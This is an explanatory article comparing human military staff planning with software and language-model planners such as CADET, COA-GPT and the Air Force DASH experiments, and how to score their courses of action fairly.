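# AI and Human Staff Officers as Military Planners: Speed, Accuracy and Errors That Look Plausible

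## What does a military planning staff produce?

Military planning means deciding, before a force acts, which units will do what, where and when. A commander makes the decisions, but staff officers, who specialise in fields such as intelligence, artillery or supply, do most of the analysis and writing behind them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines joint planning, which involves more than one service, as working out how to use military capabilities in time and space to reach objectives at an acceptable level of risk.

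Researchers have long tried to automate parts of military planning, and large language models (LLMs), AI models trained to predict text, can now draft planning documents from written instructions. Some programs propose a plan in seconds. Whether these proposals match a human staff's depends on what the staff is supposed to produce and which kind of planning is being compared.

A planning staff's central product is the course of action (COA), a proposed way to accomplish a mission. The staff normally prepares several. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into a written order.

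### From the order received to the order issued

The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 5-0, Planning* divides planning into seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis and wargaming, COA comparison, COA approval, and plans and orders development. The seven steps of the Army's military decision-making process are much the same.

Both services work under Joint Publication 5-0 (JP 5-0), the keystone document in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*. Joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgment comes first. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* for 2026 dates the current edition 1 July 2025. The Army's counterpart is Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which a November 2024 revision appears to have replaced.

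An invented mission shows how the steps fit together. At 10 on Tuesday morning, a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers receives an order from its division, the next formation up. It must seize a road bridge 40 kilometres ahead, intact, by 6 on Thursday morning so that the rest of the division can cross the river. An enemy battalion of several hundred soldiers holds the near bank. A second waits in reserve, two and a half hours' drive from the bridge. The brigade may not fire artillery into the town beside the bridge.

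To be in position on time, the brigade has to start moving at 10 p.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours after the order arrives. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters uses a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below it, which must make their own plans. The brigade staff therefore has 12 hours. Its first product is a warning order, a short notice that lets the battalions start preparing before the plan exists. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, three staff officers of a 101st Airborne Division brigade describe using an AI tool to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They sent out their warning order within an hour.

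The next step is mission analysis, in which the staff reads everything it has and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on this step, lists what it should produce: the tasks, the limits on the force, the facts, the assumptions, the information the commander still needs, the risks, and the mission restated in one sentence. The test grades models against the December 2020 edition of JP 5-0.

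The specified task in the division's order is to seize the bridge. Clearing mines from the approach road and removing any demolition charges are implied tasks, which the order doesn't state but the mission requires. The Thursday deadline is a constraint (something the brigade must do), and the ban on shelling the town is a restraint (something it must not do). If engineers have surveyed the bridge, its ability to carry tanks is a fact. It is only an assumption that the enemy reserve will stay where it is until the attack begins. If a tired officer records it as a fact, nobody sends a drone to watch the reserve, and every COA built afterwards relies on the same unchecked assumption.

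The time this takes varies greatly with the level of command. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a human planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis brief, but their scenarios are international crises with ten to twelve source documents each. The bridge brigade, by contrast, has to finish mission analysis on Tuesday afternoon.

Then the staff develops COAs. For the bridge it might sketch three:

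- One battalion attacks the near bank along the main road to hold the enemy's attention, while a second crosses in boats five kilometres upstream and takes the bridge from behind.
- Helicopters land a battalion on the far bank at night, and the rest of the brigade drives up the road to join it.
- The whole brigade attacks along the main road behind heavy artillery fire, kept clear of the town.

Each course of action (COA) is still only a concept. Students at the Air Command and Staff College, the Air Force school for mid-career officers, must describe a COA with a written narrative, a sketch, and a task organisation, which lists the units under each commander. They also brief the capabilities it needs and how the force will deploy and resupply. At Fort Polk, the plans officer worked out the concepts by hand at a map with the commander and the operations officer, and the brigade deliberately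 did not use its AI tools for that step.

Wargaming turns a concept into a detailed plan. The staff plays each COA forward as a sequence of action, reaction and counteraction, against the enemy's most likely response, the most dangerous one, or both. In the upstream crossing, the brigade attacks at 2:00 a.m. The enemy reserve reacts by heading for the bridge and arrives at 4:30. The counteraction is to send missile teams across in the first boats to block the reserve's road by 4:00. Nobody had thought of the missile teams when the COA was a sketch, so the staff must now find them boats, ammunition and a route.

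*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes this step for an Army division with 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons. Three or four officers typically spend two to eight hours on it, expanding each high-level concept into hundreds of supporting tasks. Kott and colleagues chose to automate this step because they consider it the most time-consuming part of the Army's process. Eight hours would use up two-thirds of the bridge brigade's 12 hours.

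The staff records the result in a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods as columns and functions as rows. A very small one for the upstream crossing might look like this:

| Function | 10 pm to 2 am | 2 am to 4 am | 4 am to 6 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy (expected) | Holds near bank; reserve stays in place | Reserve drives for the bridge | Reserve tries to break through |
| Manoeuvre | Both battalions move up | First Battalion attacks near bank; Second Battalion and missile teams cross by boat | Missile teams block the road; Second Battalion takes the bridge |
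| Artillery | Silent | Fires on near-bank trenches outside the town | Fires on the reserve's road |
| Engineers | Clear mines from main road; bring boats forward | Run the boats | Remove demolition charges |
| Intelligence | Drone watches the reserve | Drone follows the reserve | Drone looks for a second counterattack |
| Supply | Refuels vehicles before the attack | Moves ambulances up | Sends ammunition over by boat |

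An officer reads down a column of the matrix to see everything that has to happen at once, and along a row to see whether one unit has too much to do. Here the engineers must clear mines and carry boats forward in the same four hours, at sites five kilometres apart, which is a problem for a brigade with one engineer company. Kott and colleagues stress that the purpose of the analysis is to find out whether the COA can work, how likely it is to succeed against a particular enemy response, and when the units depend on one another, rather than to script the battle.

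The comparison and approval steps are shorter. The staff rates the surviving COAs against criteria the commander has approved. For the bridge, these might be the chance of taking it undamaged, the expected losses and the dependence on good weather. The helicopter landing could rate best on taking the bridge undamaged and worst on dependence on weather. The staff then recommends a COA to the commander, who makes the final choice.

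The last step is writing the order itself, which has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Much of this work is clerical. At Fort Polk, the plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft in the Army's format. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Its officers believe most brigade staffs are considerably slower under the same pressure, but they timed no other staff. Because AI tools helped throughout, the 23 hours cannot serve as a human baseline (the performance of unaided planners on the same task).

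### How a staff screens a course of action

The Air Command and Staff College teaches five tests of whether a course of action (COA) is valid. A COA has to pass all five before it deserves a commander's attention, and a COA for the bridge could fail any of them. Army and Air Force planners call the first test suitability; joint planners have called it adequacy.

- Suitable, or adequate: the COA accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance. A plan that destroys the enemy battalion on the near bank but gives it time to blow up the bridge fails, however well the fighting goes.
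- Feasible: the force has the time, space and resources. Suppose the engineers own 12 boats, each carrying ten soldiers and making three round trips an hour. They can move 360 soldiers an hour, so a plan that puts a battalion of 600 across in one hour fails. Two hours would do.
- Acceptable: the likely gain justifies the cost and risk. An attack that takes the bridge but costs half the brigade fails if the division needs that brigade to lead the advance on Thursday afternoon.
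- Distinguishable: the COA differs in substance from the others on offer. Moving the boat crossing 300 metres further upstream does not make a second COA.
- Complete: the COA covers the whole job, including who does it, how they are to live and fight while doing it, and when it ends. A plan that takes the bridge and assigns nobody to hold it against the enemy reserve fails.

These tests are pass/fail, and a COA can pass them all and still be the worst of the three presented to the commander. The tests also differ in kind. Feasibility is often a matter of arithmetic, as with the boats, though a staff may not get the arithmetic right until it has wargamed the plan. Acceptability is a judgment about how many casualties a bridge is worth, and two experienced officers can disagree about it without either being mistaken. Distinguishability is a property of a set of COAs, so an evaluator who sees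 only one plan cannot test for it.

### Staff planning and battle management

The work described so far is deliberate staff planning, in which several specialists spend hours or weeks producing a document that other units will plan from. Battle management is a different job. In US military usage, it roughly means managing activities during a fight based on direction that the proper authority has already given. An air battle manager sits at a radar or data screen, on the ground or aboard an aircraft, and directs other aircraft on a timescale of minutes.

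Suppose a tanker aircraft develops a fault and has to leave when eight fighters are due to refuel from it in the next 15 minutes. The battle manager must decide which fighters go to another tanker, which go home, and who covers the gap. These options are also courses of action, because they assign assets to tasks in sequence, but each may be only a line or two long. The battle manager already knows the objective and has a list of available aircraft. There is no packet of documents or restated mission, and the order goes out by voice or data link.

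People easily confuse planning with battle management, partly because the vocabulary overlaps. The Mitchell Institute's *C2 Terms of Reference* (2023) lists the blending of command and control with related functions as one source of confusion in the field, and aims to explain how battle management relates to command and control. The confusion affects how people read the evidence on AI. The best-known recent comparison, the US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 and 2026, tested software against battle managers, yet accounts of it often present the outcome as a result about military planning in general. Software that outperforms a battle manager on the tanker problem may be unable to work out the implied tasks in a division's order, and a program that needs an hour to write an excellent brigade order is too slow for a battle manager with eight fighters running out of fuel.

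Commanders in both settings want speed because the enemy is moving too, and because every hour a headquarters saves gives its subordinates another hour for reconnaissance and rehearsal. Kott and colleagues quote General George S. Patton's preference for a good plan now over a perfect plan next week, but that preference doesn't justify a bad plan. Once an order goes out, thousands of people base their preparations on it, and a mistake becomes harder to find and correct with every hour. The AI tools at Fort Polk miscalculated some travel times by thirty to sixty minutes, and the section chiefs caught the errors before anyone acted on them. In the bridge plan, the missile teams reach the road at 4 and the enemy reserve arrives at 4:30. If an error of that size stayed in the order, the enemy could reach the bridge first, while Second Battalion was still on the far bank with only boats to bring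 it back.

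## How does software generate a course of action?

How a planning program builds a plan determines whether it would catch a half-hour timing error or introduce one. Some programs expand a human's sketch using rules that experts wrote. Optimisers search for the allocation of weapons or aircraft that scores best on a formula. The newest planners have an LLM write the course of action as text, and recent designs pass part of that work to rules, solvers or simulators.

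### Expanding a sketch by rules

Kott and colleagues built the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) to automate wargaming. Work on it began in 1996 at the Carnegie Group, a software company (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016, *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*). The commander still chooses the scheme of manoeuvre, and CADET turns it into a synchronization matrix. In a blind test, officers graded its results about the same as those of human staffs.

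The user draws the course of action on a digital map, and an editing program converts the drawing into formal statements. A typical input has 5 to 50 units with their positions and strengths, 50 to 500 map features such as boundaries and passable corridors, and 2 to 20 high-level activities covering both sides. Another 2 to 20 statements specify the timing between activities. For the bridge mission, the activities might be "First Battalion attacks the near bank", "Second Battalion seizes the bridge from upstream" and "enemy reserve counterattacks".

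CADET then repeats a cycle until no activity needs further detail:

1. It picks the most urgent activity, favouring those with little freedom in their timing and those that belong to the main effort.
2. It expands that activity. A rule for each type of activity generates the smaller tasks it requires, such as a move into firing range or a stop for fuel.
3. It finds a route for any movement with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network. The cost can be travel time or exposure to the enemy.
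4. It narrows the timetable. Every task has a window of possible start and end times, and a timing rule that links two tasks shrinks those windows.
5. It assigns a unit. The program takes the first suitable unit on its list and tries each start time in the window until it finds one when the unit is free. If there is none, it tries the next unit.
6. It estimates the fuel, ammunition and casualties that the task will cost and records them against the unit.

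In the bridge plan, suppose the missile teams must be in position no more than 30 minutes before the enemy reserve arrives at 4:30, which gives them a window from 4:00 to 4:30. If the boats cannot land them until 4:20, the window shrinks to ten minutes. If the boats cannot land them until 4:40, no start time is left, and the program detects that the plan cannot work as drawn.

Each pass through the cycle adds 10 to 20 tasks, about 5% of the finished plan. Kott and colleagues found that much larger or much smaller increments gave worse plans. They mixed the calculations together because each depends on the others. A unit's route determines when it arrives, its arrival time determines whether the enemy is already there, and the enemy's presence determines what the unit has to do. The finished plan can contain up to 500 tasks, and CADET produced one in about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

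Much of the knowledge in the rules is arithmetic. To calculate how long artillery will take to lay a minefield by firing mines, the program multiplies the number of aiming points by the rounds each one needs, then divides by the number of howitzers times their rate of fire. In an invented example, six howitzers each firing two rounds a minute would take ten minutes to cover ten aiming points that need 12 rounds each.

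Casualties are harder to estimate. CADET uses a formula adapted from one by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. The attacker's loss rate depends on the ratio of the two sides' strengths, adjusted for terrain and posture and raised to the power 0.41. Doubling the defender's strength raises the attacker's loss rate by about a third. Ground and colleagues found that Dupuy's original version gave results users did not expect, so they refitted it with panels of serving and retired officers. This made the estimates more credible to officers, but the program now includes any misjudgment the panels shared.

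CADET accounts for enemy responses with the action, reaction and counteraction method that staffs use by hand. Kott and colleagues give the example of one unit moving forward through another's positions, which exposes both to shelling. If enemy artillery is within range, a rule adds enemy fire beginning 15 to 30 minutes before the movement. This triggers another rule, which assigns friendly units to find the guns and fire back. CADET stops at this counteraction because military experts and the developers' trials both indicated that a fourth move added detail without making the plan more useful, as too much was uncertain by then.

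The method doesn't compare alternative enemy moves as a chess program would. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a rule may therefore produce an enemy reaction that leaves the enemy open to a devastating reply. A competent enemy would avoid that move, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong.

CADET also does not undo earlier choices when it reaches a dead end, with minor exceptions. It finishes the plan and highlights the problem. The developers preferred this because a commander may accept the risk, know a way round the problem, or decide that the original sketch was wrong. In the bridge plan, CADET could highlight the overloaded engineer company and let the staff decide what to do about it.

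Ground and colleagues report that some of CADET's checks revealed that officers planning continuous drone coverage of a target generally discounted the time drones spend on refuelling and maintenance. The bridge matrix has the same weakness, since it calls for "a drone" over the enemy reserve for eight hours without showing how many aircraft that takes.

CADET cannot represent anything outside its knowledge base. If nobody has written a rule for crossing a river by boat, it cannot plan the upstream crossing. The rules that break activities into smaller tasks take the most work to write and maintain. The user supplies the scheme of manoeuvre as a sketch, so if the idea is bad, the plan CADET builds from it will be bad too, even if it contains 500 tasks.

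### Searching for the best allocation

CADET looks for a workable plan and makes no claim to find the best one. An optimiser starts from a numerical measure of success and looks for the decision that does best on it. The classic military example is the weapon-target assignment problem, which asks how many of each type of weapon to send against each target. In its standard form, the task is to

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

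where:

- i stands for a type of weapon and j for a target;
- Vⱼ is the value of destroying target j, a number that people choose;
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j;
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i sent against target j, a whole number that the optimiser has to find;
- Σⱼ means add up over all targets, and Πᵢ means multiply over all weapon types.

A further condition limits the optimiser to the weapons the force has. The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that a target survives one weapon of a given type. Raising it to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that the target survives all the weapons of that type, and the product over all types gives its chance of surviving everything sent against it. The whole sum is the expected total value of the surviving targets.

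Suppose a force has two missiles and one glide bomb to use against a missile launcher worth 10 points and a radar worth 6. A missile has a 0.6 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.5 chance of destroying the radar. The bomb has a 0.3 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar. Sending both missiles at the launcher and the bomb at the radar leaves an expected surviving target value of 10 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.2 = 2.8 points. Sending one missile at each target and the bomb at the radar leaves 4.6. If the force uses all three weapons, there are six possible allocations, and 2.8 is the lowest value any of them leaves.

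There are soon too many possible allocations to check one by one. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. Optimisers therefore rule out large groups of allocations without examining each one, or use shortcuts that find a good answer without proving it is the best. The output is a set of numbers, the xᵢⱼ, which a planner can read as a list of which weapons go to which targets.

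The kill probabilities are inputs to the formula. Analysts typically calculate each one by multiplying the chance that the weapon functions, the chance that it reaches and hits the target, and the chance that a hit destroys a target of that kind. If those are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, the kill probability is about 0.6. The estimates come from test firings, engineering models of how targets break and simulations of enemy defences, with expert judgment where there is no data. US planners use the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals, which compile estimates of weapons' effects.

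An optimiser cannot detect a wrong probability. If the enemy has moved the launcher into a concrete shelter and each missile's real chance of destroying it is 0.2, the expected value of the surviving targets is 7.6 points. The program still outputs 2.8 and labels the allocation optimal.

The formula also leaves out much of what makes up a COA. Multiplying the survival chances assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, but two missiles sent to the same wrong coordinates will both miss. The formula also assumes that all the weapons are fired at once, so nobody can check the damage before firing again. An analyst who wants to include refuelling, routes, jamming support or a ban on shelling a town has to add them as extra variables or conditions, and each addition makes the problem harder to solve.

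Kott and colleagues considered game-theoretic optimisation for CADET, which looks for a strategy that works well against an opponent who is also choosing well. They rejected it because such methods generate their own strategy, while CADET had to follow the commander's. They also thought these methods suited movement and firing better than activities like coordination between units. As a result, CADET could not devise a sophisticated strategy itself.

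### Having a language model write the plan

An LLM planner doesn't need a hand-written rule for every activity or a formula for success. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planner of the same name from the U.S. Army's research laboratory. It used OpenAI models from late 2023, now several generations old, but its basic design is still a useful guide to how an LLM can turn a mission into orders.

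The input to COA-GPT is mostly text. Fixed instructions give the LLM the role of a commander's assistant and include short doctrine excerpts, which list six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The next part is the mission, which is to cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy the hostile forces and seize an objective. The terrain description gives the names and coordinates of four bridges. A list in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, gives the identity number, type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. One version also takes a map image.

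The LLM predicts a continuation of the prompt, one fragment of text at a time. It doesn't use a routing algorithm or a formula for calculating losses. Because the mission is in the prompt, a new map or a new enemy requires only new text. Goecks and Waytowich contrast this with a reinforcement learning program, which needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the same scenario by trial and error.

The output is also JSON. It contains a name for the COA, a paragraph on the overall strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The only two commands available are to move to a point, attacking enemies met on the way, and to engage a particular enemy unit. Ordinary code translates the commands into moves in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which the researchers had recreated the battlefield.

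COA-GPT shows a human the plan as arrows on a map with a short summary, and the human can type comments before the simulated battle starts. The experiments used two fixed comments. One was an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other was an instruction to assign the scout unit alone to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. The LLM rewrote the plan after each comment. After approval, the simulator ran the plan several times and counted losses. The best version scored slightly below a human expert who could steer units throughout the battle.

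COA-GPT had only two commands, and its orders had no start time. Each unit followed its order until the battle ended or someone issued a new plan. It therefore could not express the upstream crossing, in which the missile teams must block a road by 4:00 and the artillery must stay silent until 2:00. It also had no commands for supply, engineering work or holding a unit in reserve.

The strategy paragraph has a deeper weakness, which is that nothing checks its claims against travel times or supplies. The instructions require the LLM to explain there why each COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests a staff applies. The simulator provides a partial check, but its enemy units mostly stay in fixed positions at the crossings. The model answer in the published instructions also gives an infantry unit a "move" command that is not one of the two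 permitted commands, an inconsistency that a simple program could detect.

### Adding databases, solvers and checks

An obvious design is to combine an LLM, which is good at reading untidy orders, with a solver, which is good at arithmetic. The idea of combining planners predates LLMs. Ground and colleagues describe a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that connected CADET to FOX-GA, a program that generated COAs. FOX-GA could propose the scheme of manoeuvre that CADET otherwise needed from a human, and CADET could fill in the detail.

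Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. An LLM would interpret the operation plan during mission analysis, while other AI models would process photographs, video, speech and text to assess the terrain and the enemy. Rules would encode doctrine, and learned models would add speed and adaptability. Wargaming models matched to the size of the unit would then test the courses of action.

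Park and colleagues argue for combining methods because each makes up for a weakness in another. Officers can inspect a rule, but rules cover only what someone wrote down. A network trained to go straight from raw data to a decision is fast, but a commander who must justify an order cannot easily see why the network chose as it did. They also stress that a wrong forecast of the enemy's plan spoils every friendly plan built on it, and adding more software at the planning stage would not repair that. Their framework is conceptual, and they note that secrecy leaves few public details or tests of complete systems for judging how mature the technology is.

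The bridge mission shows how such a combination might work. An LLM reads the division's order and fills in a form with the deadline, the tasks and the ban on shelling the town. A database supplies the number of boats and the positions of the units. The LLM proposes an upstream crossing, and a scheduling program calculates that the 12 boats need an hour and 40 minutes to move a battalion. A rule checker finds that no unit has orders to hold the bridge after its capture. A simulator then models the enemy reserve's advance to the bridge. The LLM receives the failures as text and drafts the plan again.

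This catches many of the errors that COA-GPT would let through, but not errors in the translation between components. If the LLM copies 12 boats into the form as 21, the scheduling program will calculate that the battalion can cross in 57 minutes, which is correct for 21 boats but not for 12. A database would prevent that error by supplying the number directly, but no database records whether the commander would accept losing the bridge to save a company. The LLM has to infer that from the order, or a human has to enter it.

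### The Air Force's list of decisions

The US Air Force has instead started by working out which decisions software might support, before choosing the software. Its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage describes command decisions, and each entry specifies a choice someone has to make and the information needed to make it. The team responsible for the Advanced Battle Management System, the service's programme for connecting sensors, headquarters and weapons, developed the model in 2022.

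According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, officials began work on the model because companies were demonstrating impressive technology built on flawed or outdated ideas of battle management. Such tools might help commanders make bad decisions sooner. The team began with 13 battle management functions. A speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024) describes 12 more for planning, worked out with the Navy. The speaker says the battle management part specifies what information one command post must pass to another, whatever equipment each uses.

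By the time DefenseScoop published *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the full model had 52 functions in four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. A government notice reposted by FedOps (2026) lists only three areas, omitting battle analysis.

The DASH experiments of 2025 tested three of the battle management functions, one at a time:

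- "Perceive actionable entity" determines which actions against or for something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. The action might be a strike or a resupply.
- "Match effectors" chooses the best available means for the chosen action. This is roughly the decision that the weapon-target assignment formula addresses.
- "Generate battle courses of action" takes that match and works out everything else it needs.

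A solicitation on BidNet Direct, a tender-listing site, defines the last of these more exactly. Given a desired effect and the weapon or unit that will produce it, the software must find the supporting effects and build a "web of events" that takes every participant through the action to wherever it ends up afterwards. If the match is a bomber against a missile site, the web might include a tanker, a jamming aircraft, the suppression of air defences along the route and a base to land at. In DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account of the December 2025 experiment, Colonel John Ohlund says that a bomber may have several ways to reach its target, each needing different support, and that software can work out many of them while people carry out only a few.

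Separate software services can then each serve one function. A company that is good at matching weapons to targets need not build a whole command system, and the Air Force can replace one service without changing the rest. In Brown's official account, *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, the services analyse data and make recommendations, while human operators make the final decisions. The Air Force has since begun combining these services. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes a May 2026 experiment that was the first of these sprints to span several decisions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in a later DASH event, a government-owned program called an orchestrator ran competing vendors' applications in one environment.

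This approach is in some tension with the experience of CADET's developers, Kott and colleagues, who concluded that planning, scheduling and routing depend on each other too closely to be solved usefully as separate problems. The Air Force is dividing up decisions rather than calculations, which may be easier, but the decisions still depend on each other. If "match effectors" picks a bomber and the next service finds that no tanker can reach it, the choice of bomber was wrong, and the services need some way to send the problem back. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, told DefenseScoop that he wasn't sure it had yet transformed the Air Force's modernisation effort, though he thought the experiments had shown that the approach was technically feasible.

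Press reports sometimes confuse the Transformational Model with the software built from it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* presents the model as an AI that uses software agents. The Air Force describes it as a breakdown of decisions that developers use as a specification, and any AI is in the services they build to meet it.

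No DASH vendor appears to have published how its tool works. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund said that companies received teaching sessions on the model, its requirements and the expected outputs, and that everything in between was "totally up to industry". The official account of the December experiment lists what the tools took into account, including risk, fuel, time, the make-up of the force and routes, but does not explain how they did so. The tools might have used an LLM, an optimiser, a set of rules or some mixture, so a high score for a DASH tool is not, by itself, evidence that LLMs can plan.

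## How can a machine's plan be scored against a human's?

Software that looks for fractures on X-rays is fairly easy to grade, because the bone is either broken or it isn't. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) examined 29 experiments in which doctors worked with and without machine help. Twenty-four measured how often the doctors were right, and only two asked an outside panel of experts to judge the work. A military plan has no correct answer to compare it with. More than one of the concepts for the bridge could succeed, and two good staffs with the same order would write different plans. Plans written in trials are rarely used against a real enemy, so evaluators need a substitute for combat results.

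### Four ways to score a plan

Suppose the plan for the upstream crossing has two faults when the evaluators receive it. The missile teams get to their blocking position at 4:40, ten minutes after the enemy reserve arrives at the bridge. No unit has orders to hold the bridge after the brigade takes it.

One method is to have experienced officers grade the plan without knowing whether a human or a machine wrote it. Style can reveal the author, so when Kott and colleagues tested CADET, they also tidied copies of some human plans to look machine-made and added spelling mistakes to copies of some of the software's plans. Blind judging measures how good a plan seems to a professional reader. A careful judge will probably notice that nobody holds the bridge, but the late missile teams are harder to spot because the judge would have to recalculate the boat trips. Hiding the author also does not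 remove judges' other preferences. Some of CADET's judges strongly disliked its large, detailed matrices, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time making them.

A quicker method is for experts at the trial to pass or fail each course of action (COA) as it appears. The DASH results take this form, giving the percentage of COAs that were viable. This method measures whether a plan is good enough to use and suits a trial that produces hundreds of short plans. But a COA that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one, and a hurried expert can miss the same timing error that a blind judge can. Experts who watched the software produce the plan also know where it came from.

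Experts can instead write a checklist before anyone starts planning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require each item in MA-Bench to test one claim, have a pass/fail answer, and be gradable without opening the source documents. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, uses a similar method for the law of war. Three military-law experts broke legal principles into checklists, and a language model grades each answer against them.

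Checklists are good at catching omissions. The faulty plan would fail an obvious item such as "Assigns a unit to hold the bridge". But it might still pass separate items for the boat landing, the blocking position and the artillery, even though their times don't fit together. A clever idea that the experts didn't foresee also earns no points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that experts would need to rate whole briefs against the source documents to show that a higher score means a better analysis.

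The last method is to run the plan in a simulator and measure the outcome. If the simulator models the road and the enemy reserve, it will show that the missile teams are late even if nobody suspected it. But the score only measures success under the simulator's rules. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates thousands of alternative plans for a battalion and uses field manuals to estimate the outcome of each from factors such as force ratios and expected rates of advance. Such a calculation would not penalise a plan for shelling the town unless someone added the ban. Searching thousands of plans for the highest score also tends to favour those that benefit from a mistake in the simulator.

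The scoring rule matters as much as the simulation. In the COA-GPT experiments, Goecks and Waytowich awarded 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge. Under this rule, two plans that each get nine units across with no retreats would both score 110 if one destroyed four enemy units and lost two of its own, while the other destroyed ten and lost eight. A commander who needed the force again that afternoon would prefer the first plan.

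### What "percent viable" leaves open

The percentage of a program's COAs that are rated viable depends partly on who judges them and by what criteria. The official DVIDS account of DASH 3, held in September 2025, gives 97% for the best software and 48% for the humans, but it does not identify the judges, define "viable and tactically valid" or give the number of COAs. The number matters because it affects the margin of error. A score of 48% could mean 12 viable COAs out of 25, which at the usual 95% confidence level is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 67%, or 120 out of 250, which is compatible with 42% to 54%.

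A COA can fail only on conditions the scenario includes. The DASH simulations did not fully model weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. A COA that would fail in thick cloud would therefore pass unless someone added cloud to the scenario.

The judges also need a rule for plans that are mostly right. Suppose each COA has an independent 90% chance of passing each of the five doctrinal tests. If failing one test fails the COA, the program scores only 0.9⁵, or 59%. Under a more forgiving rule, the same plans could score close to 90%. One DASH 3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions". Whether such a plan counts as viable depends on whether the judges allow for the corrections an officer would make.

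Near-duplicates can raise or lower the percentage of COAs that are viable. Suppose a program offers ten COAs for the bridge, six of which are the same upstream crossing with the landing site moved a few hundred metres. The ten COAs then contain five distinct ideas. If the crossing and one of the other four COAs work, 70% of the COAs are viable but only 40% of the ideas are. If the crossing has a fatal flaw and the other COA still works, the figures are 10% and 20%.

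When software produces plans in bulk, many of them can share a fault, which makes them much weaker evidence than the same number of independent plans. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, the second experiment of 2025, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault caused more than two-thirds of the failures. An evaluator would therefore learn more from extra problems than from extra solutions to the same 20.

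### A fair human baseline

A comparison is misleading if the humans and the software take different tests, even if the scoring method is perfect. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) found that studies claiming a machine had beaten humans often left out basic facts such as how many people took part and how expert they were. One study it criticises based its human score on a single person. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, researchers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

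Giving both sides the same documents may not give them equal information. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that both sides in DASH 3 received about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The humans often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the company behind the highest-scoring tool had adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages into a form its software could process. Cowley and colleagues recommend limiting how much participants have to remember, unless the researchers want to study memory. A well-organised reference sheet might do this for battle managers.

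The human planners and the machine should also have similar preparation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes vendors testing their software on wargames that resembled the baseline scenario and getting feedback from operators before their final presentations. The human equivalent would be several practice runs with an instructor's comments.

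Equal time is harder to define, since a program may finish in seconds and gain nothing from more time. Evaluators could grade the human plans at several deadlines, say after 5, 20 and 60 minutes, to see how much of the software's advantage disappears when people have longer to think. The type of control can also be unequal. In the COA-GPT experiments, the human had the advantage of steering units throughout the battle, while the software gave each unit one order at the start.

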